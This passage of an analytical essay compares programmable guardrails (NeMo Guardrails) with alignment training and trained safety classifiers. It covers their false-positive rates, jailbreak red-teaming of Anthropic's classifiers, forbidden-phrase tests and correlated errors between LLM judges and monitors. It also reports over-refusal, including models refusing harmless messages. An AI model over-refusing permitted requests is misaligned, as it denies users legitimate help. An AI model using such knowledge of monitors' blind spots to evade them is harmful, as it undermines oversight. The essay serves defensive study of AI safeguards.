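NVIDIA has also moved towards trained classifiers. In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues hoped to supplement their prompted checks with custom models. The current *LLM Self-Check* guide describes its example prompts as a starting point. If the LLM doesn't follow them reliably, the guide suggests switching to a trained safety model, such as Llama Guard 3 or NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety.

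Such models produced few false positives in some recent tests. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which proposes a competing system, Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, almost the same as its rate on ToxicChat. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% for its own classifier on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

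Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) report weaker results in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They work for Domyn, an AI company with no model in the comparison, and they tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 text samples. The best, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the harmful samples, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety caught 77%. Size didn't help much, since Qwen Guard has only 4 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 33%.

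Harsh and colleagues' results also imply very high false positive rates of 46% for Qwen Guard, 39% for Nemotron Safety and 27% for Llama Guard. These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because all the safe samples came from one dataset labelled by an automatic toxicity score, and the researchers counted everything up to the midpoint of the scale as safe. A person might also have flagged some of that text. Anyone choosing a classifier from published scores therefore has to look at the test data first, especially since such tests still have no common standard, according to Artificial Analysis.

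Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA to compare classifiers on 7,232 prompts from ToxicChat and two other datasets. Like Harsh and colleagues, it scored them only on prompts, not on chatbot replies, so neither comparison can show how well an output check works by itself. The 2023 paper also left that question unanswered.

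## Programmable rails compared with alignment training

Rebedea and colleagues fault embedded rails, which are trained into a model, for being hard to change at runtime and for needing many responses labelled by people. They also claim that programmable rails are independent of the model, readable by people, and complementary to embedded rails. Their criticisms of training have aged the most, because training methods have changed a lot since 2023.

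### Changing a rule at runtime

A newspaper that uses a hosted model trained to refuse political questions can't remove those refusals. A company that wants to add a restriction, however, can write it into the prompt, and the paper counts such an instruction as a programmable rail. So the claim identifies a limit of rules stored in a model's weights, but it doesn't show that developers need a toolkit.

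Model makers have since made written rules more useful by training models to apply them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a developer's policy and a piece of content, then return a decision with written reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could supply a policy on posts about cheating. Traditional safety classifiers instead learn from thousands of examples that people labelled according to a policy, without being given the policy itself, so a new policy requires new training. gpt-oss-safeguard follows the approach of an internal OpenAI tool, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments when it applied a policy. This training teaches the model to apply policies in general, so developers can supply their own later.

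*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with more than twenty built-in categories of harmful content, which developers can adjust with a written policy in the full version. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored only 46% on a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right for every policy. The model it was built from scored 33%, and gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model, scored 43%. On ToxicChat, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores of about 0.80. The toolkit's prompted check had an F1 of only 0.27, calculated from its precision and recall in NVIDIA's 2024 test. But the smaller gpt-oss model reached 0.76 without the extra training,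 so most of the difference probably comes from newer models and better prompts. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy.

Even a model trained to put the developer's instructions above the user's doesn't always do so. OpenAI tested whether users could trick its models into writing a phrase that the developer had forbidden, such as "access granted". The larger gpt-oss model resisted 91% of the time and the smaller one 66%. A few lines of code that searched each reply for the phrase would have caught every exact copy. Rules outside the model therefore have a clear advantage when a program can check them without an LLM. The politics rule doesn't allow such a check, because something has to recognise a political question first.

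### The need for human labels

The paper notes that an LLM can provide the feedback instead of people, and Anthropic has used LLMs in a similar way to train safety classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and block. An LLM then generated requests and replies for each category, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. To add a rule, people write a few sentences, and the developer then generates new data and retrains the classifiers.

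Anthropic still had to test whether the classifiers worked, so it invited 405 participants to try to get past an early version. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Programmable rails need testing too, and Rebedea and colleagues tell developers to test theirs thoroughly before putting an application into production. Topical rails also use labelled data, and they worked much better with a full set of labelled messages than with one example per intent. With the toolkit, though, a developer can add an example and try it immediately, without a training run.

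### CantTalkAboutThis and the topic-control model

Three of the paper's five authors turned to alignment training in *CantTalkAboutThis*. Sreedhar and colleagues used LLMs to produce nearly all of their dataset. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health and insurance, with detailed instructions for a chatbot in each scenario. For every scenario, an LLM then wrote two conversations that followed the instructions and five off-topic messages, or distractors, to insert into each conversation. They made one version of the conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. Because OpenAI's terms ruled out commercial use of models trained on that version, they made another with Mixtral, an open model.

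The trained model's near-perfect refusal rate came from a test with machine-written distractors. Two experts then wrote 100 harder ones for 20 of the banking conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused only about half of them. Training raised the refusal rate of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 16% to 81%. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model rose from 10% to 75% with the GPT-4 data and to 95% with the Mixtral data. However, a fifth of the Mixtral-trained version's refusals were to messages it should have answered.

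The human-written distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the conversation. When a chatbot has just confirmed a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is obviously off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. Nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations got longer.

The training also helped with other tasks. On a benchmark of rule-following in games and security scenarios, the 43-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Its recall on ToxicChat rose from 60% to 76% with slightly better precision, although the training data had no examples made for content moderation. A Colang flow for one topic can't produce such general improvement. However, the test with human distractors covered only banking, and only about 2% of the rules in the training data's instructions forbade a subject outright,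 so the test is weak evidence about a rule like "don't discuss politics".

NVIDIA later used the Mixtral version to train an 8-billion-parameter topic-control model based on Llama 3.1. Sreedhar and colleagues had trained chatbots to refuse off-topic messages themselves, but this model only classifies messages. It reads the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic" for the latest message. A company can use it alongside whatever LLM writes the replies.

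NVIDIA's *Topic Control* explains how to run the model as an input check inside NeMo Guardrails. The developer adds the model to the configuration and lists the rules in a prompt. One sample rule is not to answer questions about politics or religion. The rule itself doesn't need a Colang flow, and Sreedhar and colleagues describe plain language as more accessible and intuitive than Colang.

The topic-control model seems to belong to both of the paper's categories. Its ability to recognise off-topic messages comes from training, but the rule is text that the developer can edit. The same is partly true of the original toolkit, where an LLM uses abilities gained in training to interpret Colang rules. The distinction still works if it refers to the rule rather than to the whole system, because in practice it determines whether a company can change the rule by editing text or has to retrain the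 model.

| Mechanism | What states the rule | What a change requires | What applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Example answers and ratings | New training | The main LLM |
| Instruction in the prompt | Plain language | Editing text | The main LLM |
| Colang flow | Colang and sample messages | Editing text | An LLM and the runtime |
| Topic-control model | Plain language | Editing text | A separate trained model |
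| gpt-oss-safeguard | Plain language | Editing text | A separate trained model |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Plain language, then generated examples | New data and training | Separate trained models |

By this test, the topic-control model enforces a programmable rail. Constitutional Classifiers are closer to embedded rails, even though their rules are written in plain language, because editing the constitution has no effect until Anthropic retrains the classifiers.

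### Moving rules between models

The company's politics flow can run on a different LLM without changes, but it may start less reliably, since accuracy on the banking test varied widely between models. Rebedea and colleagues also wrote different prompts for different models, and they note that the similarity-matching threshold becomes an important setting. A company that switches suppliers can keep its Colang file, but it has to repeat its tests and may have to rewrite the prompts for the new model.

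A portable Colang file still has some value because, as Rebedea et al. point out, developers can use the same rails to compare several models. A trained rail can't be transferred this way, because the new weights belong to one model. Developers can reuse the training data, though, and NVIDIA has used versions of the CantTalkAboutThis data on at least three models. Each reuse requires another training run, whereas a Colang file needs only new tests.

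### What a person can read

A Colang file shows what the chatbot should do after a message labelled "ask about politics", but not which messages the LLM will label that way. The moderation checks reveal even less, since they return only yes or no. Sharma and colleagues claim similar interpretability for their trained classifiers, because anyone with the constitution can read what the classifiers should block. In both cases, people still have to test whether the system behaves as intended.

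Another advantage of topical rails is that developers can read the canonical form, which determines the flow the runtime follows. If the chatbot answers a political question because the LLM labelled it "ask about tariffs", the developer can find the wrong label and add an example to correct it.

Written reasoning from a safety model is less dependable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain made-up material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was supposed to apply. Some newer classifiers don't reason in words. *RealGuard* (2026) describes one that reasons with internal numbers and uses a separate component to write a short explanation on request. That explanation is separate from the decision, whereas the toolkit uses canonical forms in making its decisions.

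Readable rules can still conflict. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) reviewed NeMo Guardrails and two other open-source tools in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They concluded that all three provide only basic infrastructure, such as a rule language and example workflows, without showing how to build a satisfactory guardrail from it. They also argue that languages like Colang apply each rule independently, and that what happens when rules conflict is unclear. For example, a customer's question about how a candidate's tariff plan would affect a product's price could match both a politics flow and a pricing flow. In the NeMo Guardrails paper's design, the LLM effectively picks between the flows when it chooses a canonical form, and the developer can't tell from either flow which one it will pick.

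Dong and colleagues also want guardrails with provable limits on how often they fail, which existing tools seldom offer. This is a fair criticism of the toolkit, but alignment training offers no such proof either. Their claim that the toolkit's effectiveness is closely tied to its search for similar stored messages is too narrow. The search only selects examples for the prompt, and results differ widely between LLMs given the same stored examples, so the model also matters a great deal.

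### Adding rails to an aligned model

Rebedea and colleagues call their approach "not a perfect solution" and so advise against using it alone. They also describe the toolkit's sample applications as demonstrations that developers should customise and strengthen before relying on them.

In the NeMo Guardrails paper's moderation test, the programmable checks blocked more harmful prompts than either model refused by itself. This is the paper's best evidence that programmable rails and alignment training complement each other.

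The text-davinci-003 model was much better at recognising harmful prompts than at refusing them. When asked to answer 100 harmful prompts, it refused only 24. Adding the input check raised the number blocked to 87, including any prompts that passed the check but that the model then refused. If the model refused the same 24 prompts both times, the check must have flagged at least 63. The check made use of an ability to recognise harmful requests that the model's training had not turned into refusals.

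More training might have achieved the same thing, but the researchers never trained either model further and compared the result with the toolkit. Without any checks, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked almost as many harmful prompts as text-davinci-003 did with both checks, and the difference could be due to chance. Switching to the newer model therefore did about as much as adding the rails, though the two models differ in more than their alignment training. OpenAI has since begun teaching its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and training them to reason about those policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment, so that the model that answers also makes the safety judgment.

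A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would give one copy alignment training, put the toolkit's checks around the other, and test both on the same harmful and harmless prompts. They could then add the checks to the aligned copy to see how much the checks still contribute.

### How independent is the second check?

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same messages, 10% do. The toolkit's moderation rails may use the same LLM that writes the replies, so the rails and the LLM's alignment training likely miss some of the same messages.

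In the paper's tests with gpt-3.5-turbo, the checks stopped about six of the seven harmful prompts that the model's own training had failed to stop. That is encouraging, but with so few prompts the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

Using a different company's LLM as the judge might reduce the overlap without removing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

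The 60% figure doesn't carry over to a yes/no safety check, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong about the same message. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence because it tested LLMs as judges of whether other models' answers were right. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Both studies used exam questions, so they bear more directly on fact-checking than on moderation.

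Anthropic tested overlap between safety checks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared two classifiers built from LLMs with a probe, a simple formula that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The two LLM classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than the probe's scores were to an LLM classifier's. Combining the probe with an LLM classifier gave better protection than combining the two LLM classifiers. In this case, a different kind of check added more than a second LLM did, even though the probe depends entirely on the model it protects.

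### Trained classifiers around aligned models

Constitutional Classifiers provide stronger evidence for layering than the 2023 test. Anthropic's model already had alignment training, but on its own it refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. Sharma and colleagues found that it refused more than 95% with the first classifiers added. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

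The next version added much less computation, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This is mainly because the probe, which takes little compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break it, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.019 per thousand for the earlier design.

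These classifiers mainly target information about weapons capable of mass harm, a much narrower job than the toolkit's general check of whether a reply is lawful, ethical and harmless. Their low refusal rates therefore don't show what a general moderation check could achieve. The company also tested its own system. The results still support Rebedea and colleagues' advice to combine safeguards, but they give less support to their original method of prompting an LLM. Sharma and colleagues tried prompted classifiers first, then chose trained ones, partly because training let them fix weaknesses systematically and use less computing power.

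Safeguards that reason at length can use far more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. It limits this use with small classifiers that select what the reasoning model reviews. A company that rents an LLM can do the same with separate classifiers, but it usually can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.
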